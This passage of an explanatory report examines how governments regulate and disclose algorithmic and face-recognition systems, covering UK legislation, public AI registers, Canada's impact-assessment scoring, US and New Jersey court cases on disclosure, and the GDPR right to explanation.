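On 4 November 2026 the government said it would put police face recognition on a statutory footing. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises specific powers and obligations for law enforcement and other public bodies that use the technology. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of the existing watchdogs, with powers to "monitor compliance and enforce standards". The government also promises to keep the rules for police and private companies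 consistent.

A watchdog with those powers could fill the main gap left by Bridges, because it could ask for a police force's test results without waiting for a member of the public to sue.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November and called the legislation urgent. He had seen live deployments in which practice differed from force to force. But his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists questions the government has yet to settle. He asks who will judge whether a particular technology works well enough to use, how national technical standards will emerge, and how the rules will be enforced on businesses. He also asks which safeguards will be in the statute and which in a code of practice, and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise.

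The answers will decide whether Britain gets a testing law. A duty to meet national standards would be close to Virginia's minimum score requirement if the standards included error rates, but much weaker if they only required police forces to consider accuracy. The government plans to include the framework in its Police Reform Bill.

### Does testing legitimise surveillance?

Some critics would object to live face recognition even if the software never made a mistake. Big Brother Watch, whose director brought the 2026 case with Shaun Thompson, wants Parliament to prohibit the technology. Its main argument is that people in Britain do not have to identify themselves to the police unless officers suspect them of something, and a camera that checks every passing face reverses that principle. The group argues that such indiscriminate surveillance can never be a proportionate interference with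 human rights, and that it may deter people from joining a protest.

On this view, accuracy can make matters worse, since a camera that recognises everyone is a more powerful surveillance tool than one that misses half its targets. Testing also shifts the debate to error rates, so a good result seems to justify using the technology, and officials can respond to objections about liberty by citing a certificate about bias. The British government already plans to increase its number of live face recognition vans fivefold.

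Virginia's history gives this argument some support. Within a year, its legislature replaced a near-ban with 14 permitted uses, and the NIST score was one of the assurances that came with the change. But the permitted uses led to very little surveillance.

In September, Kimery (2026) reported in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* on a proposal that would bar federal agencies from using biometric systems, however well their algorithms scored in tests, without explicit authorisation from Congress. Virginia has now returned to a similar rule for campus police.

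Defenders of testing can reply that restrictions need evidence, much of which comes from tests. The Cambridge trial contributed to the pause in Essex. The National Physical Laboratory's findings led police chiefs to raise their threshold, though only for a month. Big Brother Watch itself cites racial bias and misidentification among its reasons for strict controls, and one of its sources is a press investigation that drew on the laboratory's work. Without tests, the police could have told Parliament that the software treated everyone alike, and no one could have proved otherwise.

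That reply is convincing about restrictions that rest on errors, but those restrictions last only as long as the errors do. An earlier bill in the Washington State Legislature, for example, would have restricted government use of face recognition until the attorney general certified, among other conditions, that independent tests of the five most widely used systems had found no statistically significant differences in accuracy between groups. That condition might have been met because the test was too small to detect a real difference. Better software might also have met it, as the Idemia algorithm did in Britain across a wide range of thresholds. In either case, the bill's protection would have weakened even though the cameras would have been just as intrusive.

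Legislators can avoid this by first deciding which uses they would reject at any level of accuracy, then requiring tests for the rest. The AI Act does so in part. It prohibits police from identifying people live in public places, except in listed circumstances, and requires conformity assessment for the systems that remain lawful. Virginia's expired act took the same approach by prohibiting police from tracking an identified person through public places in real time, regardless of the software's test score.

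## What must the public be told about a system in use?

A ban or a bad test result is of little use to people who do not know that a system exists. Governments tell the public about automated decision systems in three main ways. A register lists the systems that organisations use, with a standard entry for each. In an impact assessment, an agency sets out whom a system could harm and how it will prevent that, and some governments make agencies publish the result. A general notice, often part of a privacy policy, tells everyone who deals with an organisation which kinds of decision it automates. (Colorado and California have also legislated on notices to individuals.)

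A useful impact assessment covers the people affected, the likely harms, the tests and consultations so far, the safeguards, and the official who approved the system. A useful notice states which decisions the system is used for, what data it uses, whether a person has the final say, and where to object. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that only 18% of countries require disclosure of government algorithmic systems, the worst result among its indicators.

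### A specimen register entry

This invented entry describes a model that a benefits agency uses to choose claims for fraud checks.

| Field | Entry | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Housing Claim Risk Score, no. 014, version 3.2, in use since March 2023 | Follow the system from year to year |
| Owner and developer | Claims Review Unit, with an email address; supplier and contract number | Ask questions, request the contract |
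| Purpose and legal basis | Selects claims for review under section 12 of the Housing Support Act | Argue that the Act does not allow it |
| Data | Claim form, tax records, payment history, age | Check their own records, object to a source |
| Role in the decision | An investigator reviews claims scoring 80 or more; payments continue meanwhile | Complain if a payment stops on the score alone |
| Results, 2025 | 48,000 claims scored, 2,400 flagged, 600 of those wrong; 50 wrong in 1,000 random checks | Work out how often the model is right |
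| Results by age | Under 25: 9,600 scored, 864 flagged, 108 wrong. Others: 38,400 scored, 1,536 flagged, 492 wrong | Look for discrimination |
| Independent test | Tester, date, link to the full report | Check the method |
| Challenge | How to see the data, request human review and appeal | Contest a decision |
| Changes | Threshold lowered from 85 to 80 on 1 January 2025, with the reason | Compare results before and after |

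The results are the most useful part. Investigators found nothing wrong with 1,800 of the 2,400 flagged claims, or three in four. But a flagged claim was five times as likely to contain an error as one picked at random (25% against 5%), which is the agency's best argument for keeping the model. The agency flagged 9% of claimants under 25 and 4% of older ones, yet only 12.5% of the flagged younger claimants had an error, compared with 32% of the older ones. This suggests the model overstates the risk of errors in young people's claims, and a campaign group could take the figures to an equality regulator.

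Real registers contain much less. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, sorted the contents of national and international registers into 23 fields. All the registers had fields for a system's name and the organisation responsible. Only the French and Dutch registers had one for the legal basis, only the French and American ones for outside evaluation, and only the American one for appeals. They seem to have undercounted the fields in Britain's register. According to the Open Government Partnership, British records have one tier with a short description for general readers and another covering technical details, data, risks and purchasing. The British template also has a field for appeals.

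### How many systems are missing?

| Register | Who reports | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Central government departments and some related public bodies | 133 (mid-2026) |
| Netherlands | Public bodies; ministries have made promises to parliament | 1,507 (mid-2026) |
| Canada | Federal institutions | 409 (November 2025) |
| US | Federal agencies outside defence and intelligence | 3,611 (2025 inventory) |

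Britain launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021 and let each public body decide whether to publish. In May 2025, Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, so the voluntary scheme had produced about six in its first two and a half years. The government then made the standard compulsory for central departments, and by the end of 2025 they had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025 (*Designing transparency for government AI*). That target did not cover tools the departments had not identified, or the public bodies attached to them. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages the wider public sector to take part,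 so residents cannot rely on the register to find out whether their local police use live face recognition.

The Dutch register grew from 675 entries at the start of 2025, according to a government letter to parliament that year, to 1,507 in mid-2026. It separates high-risk AI systems (category A) from other "impactful" algorithms (category B). In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 central government organisations, some of them still experiments, and found only 5% of the systems in the register. Members of parliament have passed several motions demanding that ministries add the missing entries. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, says smaller organisations lag behind because they lack the staff to manage the technology as well as use it.

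Researchers can also look for gaps in a register by comparing it with a list that somebody else compiled. Das and Guha used Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection, and could match only nine of its 168 Dutch systems to the Dutch register and six of its 135 British systems to the British register. An unmatched system is not necessarily missing, because the lists use different names and definitions, and some projects may have ended.

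Canada's register has the opposite problem, because much of what it lists affects the public only indirectly. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, found that 86% of its 409 systems served internal purposes and only 39% were in full use. The entries come from 42 of more than 200 federal bodies and rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output. A register may improve an agency's behaviour even if few people read it, because staff have to find out which systems the agency has. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) cites earlier research that calls this a "disciplinary effect".

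### What American agencies stopped reporting

The American inventory is the largest, but its total is a poor guide to how much AI the government uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported growth of 105% in a year, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put it at nearly 70%. They used different totals for 2024, 1,757 and 2,133 respectively. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects. Agencies may also certify common commercial tools in bulk, though OMB, the White House budget office, tells them in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) to list every "high-impact" use individually.

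*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) linked entries for the same systems across three years to see how the contents changed. Matching them took considerable work because many entries had no permanent identification number and agencies renamed their systems. The number of fields in the inventory rose from 10 in 2023 to 62 in 2024, then fell to 36 in 2025. The 2025 version dropped a question about whether the software could act without direct human involvement.

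How much an agency must report about a system depends on how the agency classifies it. Agencies must answer questions about testing, monitoring and appeals only for high-impact systems in use, meaning those whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Of the 272 systems that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 and that could be linked to 2025 entries, 44 were no longer in the top category in 2025. For 16 of these, the agency had to explain why a system presumed to be high-impact was not. Agencies could class the other 28 as "not high-impact" without giving a reason, and they gave none for 18. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its systems in the category that requires an explanation.

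Agencies can also leave a question blank. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs reported that its Care Assessment Needs Score used patients' race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status. A year later it left the questions about data and demographic variables blank and gave no reason in the entry. An outsider checking the score for racial bias would need to find the older file. Das and colleagues recommend that governments keep every version and give a reason for each reclassification. They also cite an earlier review in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 inventories.

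An annual inventory may also list a system months after an agency starts using it. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app for agents in the field, in May 2025. Journalists at 404 Media revealed it in June, and the Department of Homeland Security listed it the following January. The entry gave critics an official admission that ICE had not finished an impact assessment or set up an appeal process (FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026)).

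### How Canada sets an impact level

Canadian federal departments must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using an automated system to make an administrative decision about someone, or to help an official make one. The requirement therefore covers software that only advises officials. Under the American "principal basis" test, an agency can argue that such software is not high-impact.

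The assessment is a scored questionnaire. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points. Questions about the data account for up to 55 of these points, questions about the effects on people for up to 52, and questions about the project, system, algorithm and type of decision for the rest. Another 41 questions, about consultation and safeguards, are worth up to 77 points. If a department earns at least 80% of these points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, determines the impact level. Up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

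Suppose a benefits system has 90 risk points. That is 90/169, or 53%, which puts it at Level III. With 62 points for safeguards (81%), the department can apply the deduction:

90 × 0.85 = 76.5, and 76.5/169 = 45%

The system is now at Level II. With 61 points (79%) it would have stayed at Level III, so a single point can decide which duties apply. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attached these duties to each level in its 2023 text, which the government revised in June 2025:

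| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A human decides | A human decides |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
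| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

In the example, one extra point for safeguards would remove the requirement for a human to make the final decision. Rewarding a department that consults widely and protects its data well may be justified, but those measures do not replace a person who can notice a mistake.

Another weakness of the scoring is that departments must choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. On a risk question, a department unsure whether its system could cause a particular harm therefore gets a lower score than one that has found that it could. Publishing the answers partly remedies this, because outsiders can dispute them. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* go further and provide for expert audits, a supervisory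 authority and a complaints procedure.

### The EU database and its closed section

Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the AI Act as "product safety legislation at heart", and the Act's database takes the same approach. Under Articles 49 and 71, developers must register most high-risk systems before selling them and describe their purpose, data and basic logic. Public authorities must also register their own use of a system and summarise their assessments of its effects on fundamental rights and data protection. Private employers and banks have no such duty, so a job seeker will be able to learn from the database that a hiring tool is on sale in Europe, but not which companies use it.

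Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Secrecy towards the public is easy to justify where a suspect might learn how to avoid detection. But the Act also requires less information in this section. Developers leave out the description of the system's data and logic, and authorities leave out the summaries of their assessments. Fear of tipping off suspects cannot explain these omissions, because the only readers are officials who supervise the systems.

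The 2026 amendment seems to have kept an important part of the registration duty, which requires developers to register a product in one of the Act's high-risk areas even if they conclude that it is exempt because it poses no significant risk. In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing this requirement, but the Council's negotiating position restored it, and Orrick does not list its removal among the eight main changes in the final text. Without registration, nobody outside the company would know that it had exempted itself, a problem researchers encountered with New York's hiring law. Because the high-risk rules have been delayed, the database will contain little before December 2027.

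### Privacy policies in Australia and filings in China

Australia's new duty starts on 10 December 2026, under amendments to the Privacy Act that parliament passed in 2024. It covers federal agencies and, broadly, businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million. It applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making one. The organisation's privacy policy must then state

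- the kinds of personal information the programs use,
- the kinds of decisions they make alone, and
- the kinds of decisions they help a person to make.

This requirement, unlike government registers, covers banks, insurers and employers. It also covers software that only advises, if its link to the decision is close enough. But a policy can comply in very general terms. A benefits agency could write, "We use income, tax and payment records in software that selects claims for review." A claimant would learn that such software exists and which records to check, but not how often the software is wrong or whether it flagged their own claim.

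In China, measures in force since June 2025 instead require an organisation that stores face data on 100,000 people to notify the cyberspace authority of its province, or a higher one, within 30 working days. The organisation must state the purpose, the number of faces and the security measures, and attach an impact assessment. Research and algorithm training are exempt. The regulator learns where the large databases are and can inspect them, but the measures do not require it to publish the filings. Because the threshold depends on the number of people, a shop with a watchlist of 500 does not have to file, even if it often confronts the wrong customers.

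### The SyRI judgment

A Dutch court has considered how much a government may keep secret about a system it uses. SyRI ("system risk indication") combined records from several public bodies, including tax, benefits and housing data, and used a risk model to select people to investigate for possible benefit or tax fraud. The government did not publish the model or its indicators, and did not routinely tell people that it had flagged them. Civil liberties groups and a trade union federation sued.

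On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that new technology could serve it. But an interference with private life must be proportionate, and the judges could not assess this without knowing which facts raised a person's score or how the model combined them. They also noted that the authorities had used SyRI only in "problem" neighbourhoods, which created a risk of discrimination against poor people and immigrants. Neither the court nor anyone else outside the government could check whether the system had avoided that risk.

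The authorities lost the SyRI case, like the Bridges case in Britain, partly because nobody could verify that the system was fair. The court did not find that SyRI was inaccurate or biased. Its judgment concerned the legislation, so it ended SyRI altogether, and the government did not appeal.

### Does disclosure help people cheat?

The Dutch government defended its secrecy by arguing that people who knew the indicators could adapt their behaviour. British guidance likewise lets public bodies withhold information that would allow "gaming". Only some disclosures create this risk.

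A claimant cannot fake their age, their past benefit payments or the wages an employer has reported to the tax office, so an agency can reveal that its model uses these facts without helping anyone cheat. Claimants can much more easily lie about living alone, cash income or rent paid to a friend. If an agency announced that it reviews every claim for rent above £900 a month, some people would claim £890.

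People can also change some facts without lying. If a borrower repays a debt because a bank has said that debts lower the score, the bank gains a safer customer. But if a fraud model treats claims made by telephone as less suspicious, a cheat can claim by telephone. That makes the model less accurate, though it suggests that the agency should not have relied on such weak evidence.

The objection therefore justifies withholding exact weights and cut-offs for facts that people can easily fake, but not the system's existence, legal basis, categories of data, error rates or appeal procedure. Publishing even the threshold of 80 in the specimen entry is harmless as long as claimants cannot calculate their own scores. The agency can show the sensitive details to a court, a regulator or an auditor under a duty of confidentiality. In the SyRI case, the government did not give even the judges enough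 information to verify its account of the system.

Live face recognition raises a similar problem. The Metropolitan Police announces its deployments in advance, even though a wanted person who reads the announcement can take another street.

Secrecy also protects an agency less than it seems to, because an organised gang can submit dozens of slightly different claims and see which ones lead to a review. An honest claimant with only one claim cannot experiment this way. An agency can protect itself better by checking claims against other records and reviewing some at random. Nobody can avoid a random check by studying the model, and the agency can use the results to calculate an error rate to publish in the register.

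## What can a defendant or litigant find out about the system?

A court case can reveal facts that no register contains. In the United States, the two sides exchange evidence before trial in a process called discovery, and a judge can order one side to hand over source code, test records or the full results of a search. Because this information is disclosed for a single case, the judge can also keep it from everyone else. A protective order limits who may read the material and what they may do with it. In an "in camera" review, the judge first reads it privately.

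The public may learn nothing from what a court has seen, and the next defendant may have to start again. Discovery is also useless to someone who does not know there is anything to ask for.

### Searches that defendants never hear about

Under the Supreme Court's 1963 ruling in Brady v. Maryland, American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant, including anything that damages a witness's credibility. Courts disagree about whether this covers face recognition. Some police departments say they have no duty to mention a match, because they treat it only as a lead and never arrest anyone on a match alone.

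The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) drew on records of more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states. Officers routinely left facial recognition out of their reports, writing that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means" or crediting a witness. In Coral Springs, Florida, every search result carried the message "Please do not document this investigative lead." A Louisiana detective swore that "a credible source" had pointed to Quran Reid, but the source was a face recognition program. Reid, who lived in Atlanta and said he had never been to Louisiana, spent six days in jail, until his lawyer pointed out that Reid had a mole, unlike the thief.

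The most detailed figures come from Miami, where police ran 2,500 searches over four years in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. Roughly a dozen of the people arrested, about one in 16, learned that police had used the software. The true share may be slightly higher, because reporters could not reach everyone and police ran some searches for other purposes, such as finding a suspect's social media accounts. The national rate is unknown. The Post asked more than 100 departments for records, but only 30 supplied arrest records.

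The omission matters more when police have no other evidence. *Arrested by AI*, the Online Journalism Awards' summary of the newspaper's wider investigation, says at least 15 departments arrested people with only the match connecting them to the crime. Police often tried to confirm a match by showing the photograph to an eyewitness, who may pick someone who merely looks like the culprit. If the police report leaves out the search, the defence learns only that a witness confidently identified the defendant.

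Some states and cities now have disclosure rules. Colorado has required disclosure by statute since 2022, and police in Arvada gave the Post documents showing that they had complied every time. In New Jersey, the courts require disclosure. Miami's police and prosecutors promised clearer disclosure after seeing the newspaper's findings.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let him sue the detective, holding that police may not arrest someone on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). On that view, an arrest can be unlawful if police had only a face recognition match, but a defendant who is never told about the match cannot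 challenge the arrest on that ground.

### Eric Loomis's risk score

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

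Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated the way the tool weighs its inputs as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because he could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument in July 2016. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Bradley (2016) reasoned that Loomis had seen the same scores as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers listed with them, such as how often police had arrested him. The sentencing judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

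The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores must also warn them that

- the developer keeps the weighting secret,
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals,
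- some studies have raised questions about bias against minority offenders,
- nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and
- its developer designed it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

A defendant who checked the answers could correct a wrong arrest count, but could not find out whether the program gives arrests too much weight or compares the defendant with an unsuitable group. The two sides in Loomis disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. The defence thought that being male raised the score, while the state said the program compared men with other men. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". Her colleagues had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe that might have helped. A judge learns from the warnings that the weighting is secret, but not how far wrong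 the score might be.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. That left the Wisconsin ruling in place without making it a national rule.

### Houston's teacher scores

A federal court in Texas was less tolerant of secrecy. Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, SAS software that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results compared with the state average. The program divided the estimate by its standard error, and a result below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

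Education Week (2017) reported that the teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers. SAS would not reveal its method to the teachers or the district, and the district did not check the scores. The union's expert could not reproduce them, even with far more access to the code than any teacher. The district would not promptly correct even a known mistake, because it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis and other teachers' scores might change.

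In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that the teachers had "no meaningful way" to check their scores, and allowed their due process claim to go to trial. He compared them to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court had held that the controllers were entitled to test their urine samples themselves, but the samples no longer existed.

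The judge rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging them. He held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The teachers could therefore sue over whether they could check the calculation, but not over whether it measured good teaching.

The district, like the state in Loomis, said the score was only one factor. Smith did not believe it, because the district had made low scores an official ground for ending contracts. Both cases depended largely on how much the score had counted, which a court can establish from policies and records without seeing any code.

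Smith also saw no need to make SAS reveal its secrets. If an agency bases dismissals on an algorithm that nobody can check, he wrote, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The parties settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended the use of the scores to dismiss Houston teachers, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard.

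### What Francisco Arteaga asked for

In November 2019 a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, of $8,950. A state intelligence centre ran a facial recognition search on a still from the security footage and found no match. Detectives then sent the footage to New York City's police, where an officer searched with a different still and returned a photograph of Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". The shop's manager and an employee each picked him out of a set of six photographs.

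*State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2023) lists in full the 13 items that Arteaga's lawyers asked for.

| Item sought | What it could reveal about a false match |
|---|---|
| 1. Software's name, maker, version and year | Whether that version is outdated or known to be inaccurate |
| 2. Source code | Programming faults |
| 3. Facial features measured, and their weights | Whether the match relied on features that a hat or shadow hid |
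| 4. Error rates and how testers measured them | How often the software confuses strangers, and whether the tests resembled police use |
| 5. Results in NIST's tests | How it compares with other software |
| 6. Original search photograph | Whether the face was too blurred, dark or small |
| 7. Edited copies and a list of the edits | Whether an operator altered the face, and which version produced the match |
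| 8. Matching database photograph, with its score and rank | How weak the resemblance was |
| 9. Explanation of the scoring scale | Whether a high-sounding score means much |
| 10. List of candidates | Who else resembled the robber as closely |
| 11. Database's size, sources and upkeep | How many chances there were of a false match, and whether the robber was likely to be in it |
| 12. Analyst's report and notes | Why the analyst chose this candidate over the others |
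| 13. Analyst's name and training | Whether the analyst was qualified to compare faces |

Prosecutors supplied only items 8 and 10. The trial judge denied the request for the rest, reasoning that the software had merely produced a photograph and that the witnesses' identifications had justified the arrest.

The appeals court reversed that decision in June 2023. It reasoned that if the software picks the wrong man, the witnesses look at a set of photographs that does not include the robber, so an error in the search can lead to a mistaken identification. The other candidates the software returned might also include the robber. The court rejected the state's suggestion that Arteaga get the records from New York himself, because the police there had run the search for the prosecution and were part of its team.

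The records of the search (items 6 to 10 and 12) are probably the most useful. Source code may reveal little about a neural network's learned parameters, and item 3 suits older programs that measured landmarks on the face. An expert could learn more by running the same software on the robber's picture and on photographs of people who look like him, but none of the 13 items would have allowed this.

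Arteaga got little from his victory (Route Fifty, *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency*, 2024). According to The Washington Post, the New York police declined to provide the information and prosecutors reduced the charges. By then he had spent four years in jail awaiting trial. He pleaded guilty to second-degree robbery. He said he did so to get back to his two children, and he maintains that he is innocent.

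### The Miles ruling of 2026

New Jersey's courts at first treated the 13 items as a standard list. In January 2025 the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division (2025) upheld an order for all of them in the murder case against Tybear Miles because the state did not dispute using face recognition.

Police were investigating a shooting in Jersey City. An informant who had not seen the shooting watched street footage from nearby, recognised a man he knew as "Fat Daddy" and gave police his Instagram username. Police searched with the profile picture and reported "a positive match" for Miles. One search had ranked him eighth out of ten candidates, while another had returned five pictures of him in the top five places. Relatives and acquaintances later recognised him in other footage, but no witness identified him as the killer.

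Prosecutors argued that the software was only an "investigatory tool" that they would not mention at trial, and that the informant would have led them to Miles anyway. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Public Defender* (New Jersey, 2025) replied that details of the search could show that the investigation was careless or point to another suspect.

On 24 June 2026 the state's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that prosecutors must disclose which software the police used and how they used it. In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Justice Fasciale (2026) wrote that this includes the software's maker and version, published error rates, the database and operator, the search photograph with any edits, and the matches. He called such information the "minimum necessary" for a fair trial in most cases. But he declined to apply the Arteaga list automatically, and held that a defendant must show a specific need to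 get source code or other trade secrets. Miles's lawyer had conceded that he did not know whether the code would help.

This gives defendants less than Arteaga did, but prosecutors can no longer use the most common excuse for withholding a search, that they will not rely on it at trial. They may still be unable to provide the details. The New Jersey State Police found no record of any request in the case, and the public defender's office said it was "very unclear" where the search results had come from. The Supreme Court left the trial judge to decide what should happen if the state cannot produce the information.

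### Trade secrets and protective orders

For trade secrets, the court in Miles adopted a test from State v. Pickett, a 2021 New Jersey case about DNA software. Whoever wants to withhold the information must first show a good reason. The defendant must then show a "particularized need". The judge considers how specific the request is, whether expert evidence supports it, whether a protective order could safeguard the developer's property, and any other relevant facts.

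Developers fear that a competitor could copy code that took years to write. A protective order makes a leak less likely but cannot undo one, and more people see the code with every case. The state's police chiefs' association, NJSACOP (2025), added that Miles was seeking the secrets of a tool that had played a minimal role and that prosecutors would not present at trial.

That is a good argument against handing over source code when there is strong independent evidence, or when no expert can say what they would look for in it. It does not justify withholding the search photograph, the edits made to it or the defendant's rank in the search results. Those are records of what the police did, and a competitor could not rebuild the algorithm from them. New Jersey's attorney general accepted in Miles that disclosing such basic information was prudent.

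Defendants reply that courts can protect secrets without hiding them from the defence. In Pickett, the appeals court gave the defence the DNA program's source code under a protective order. The EU's highest court took a similar approach in Dun & Bradstreet, leaving courts and regulators to weigh trade secrets against a person's right to information. This argument is most persuasive when the software's output is the main evidence, because challenging the software may then be the only defence.

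Even with confidential access, the defendant needs an expert, who costs money and may have to stay silent about a fault that affects other defendants. The access may also be too limited to settle the question, as the union's expert found in Houston.

A court can instead let the developer keep its secrets but stop the government from relying on the result, as Smith proposed in Houston. According to The Washington Post, a Minnesota judge in 2024 excluded a face recognition result from a theft case because the software did not "consistently produce accurate results". This approach works better for a score, which a school district or judge can disregard, than for a face match that has already led to an eyewitness identification. Arteaga asked the appeals court to exclude the witnesses' identifications if the state withheld the records. The court refused, so a jury could have heard two people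 identify him without learning that a face recognition search was the reason they were shown his photograph.

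## Does European law give a right to an explanation?

European law gives people a right to an explanation when software makes an important decision about them without real human involvement. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, confirmed this in 2025 after years of argument among lawyers. People can ask the organisation directly for its reasons, without starting in court as the defendants and teachers in the American cases did. Two newer laws give similar rights over some decisions that people make with a computer's help.

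### The wording of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed most uses of personal data in the EU since May 2018, although a separate directive covers police investigations. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one such decision.

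An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. It must then provide safeguards. Where it relies on a contract or consent, these include at least the right "to obtain human intervention", to express a view and "to contest the decision".

Article 15 lets people find out what data an organisation holds about them. Under paragraph 1(h), the organisation must also disclose any automated decision-making of this kind and give "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and "envisaged consequences" of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide the same information without being asked.

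Recital 71 adds the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before a law's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals do not create rights by themselves.

### The dispute among scholars

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* that the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They based this on the regulation's requirement to give people meaningful information about the logic involved in such decisions.

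Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). Their best argument is that Recital 71 and Article 22 both list human intervention, the chance to express a view and the right to challenge the decision, but only the recital lists an explanation. The European Parliament had proposed putting it in the article, so the omission looks deliberate. They also pointed out that Articles 13 and 15 use the same words for the information an organisation must provide. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects the data, before there is any decision to explain, so they read the words as meaning only general information about how the system works.

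Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it and help them exercise their GDPR rights. Someone who does not know why a bank refused them can hardly contest the refusal. Although Article 13 notices come before a decision, people can use Article 15 afterwards, when there are reasons to give.

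A rejected applicant who received general information would learn only what applies to everyone, such as that the bank considers income, debts and payment history. An explanation would identify which of the applicant's own records led to the refusal.

### When a score is itself the decision

Neither reading would have helped someone whose case fell outside Article 22, and credit agencies argued that their scores fell outside it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), a lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

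The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore affected OQ significantly, even though SCHUFA did not decide whether to grant the loan.

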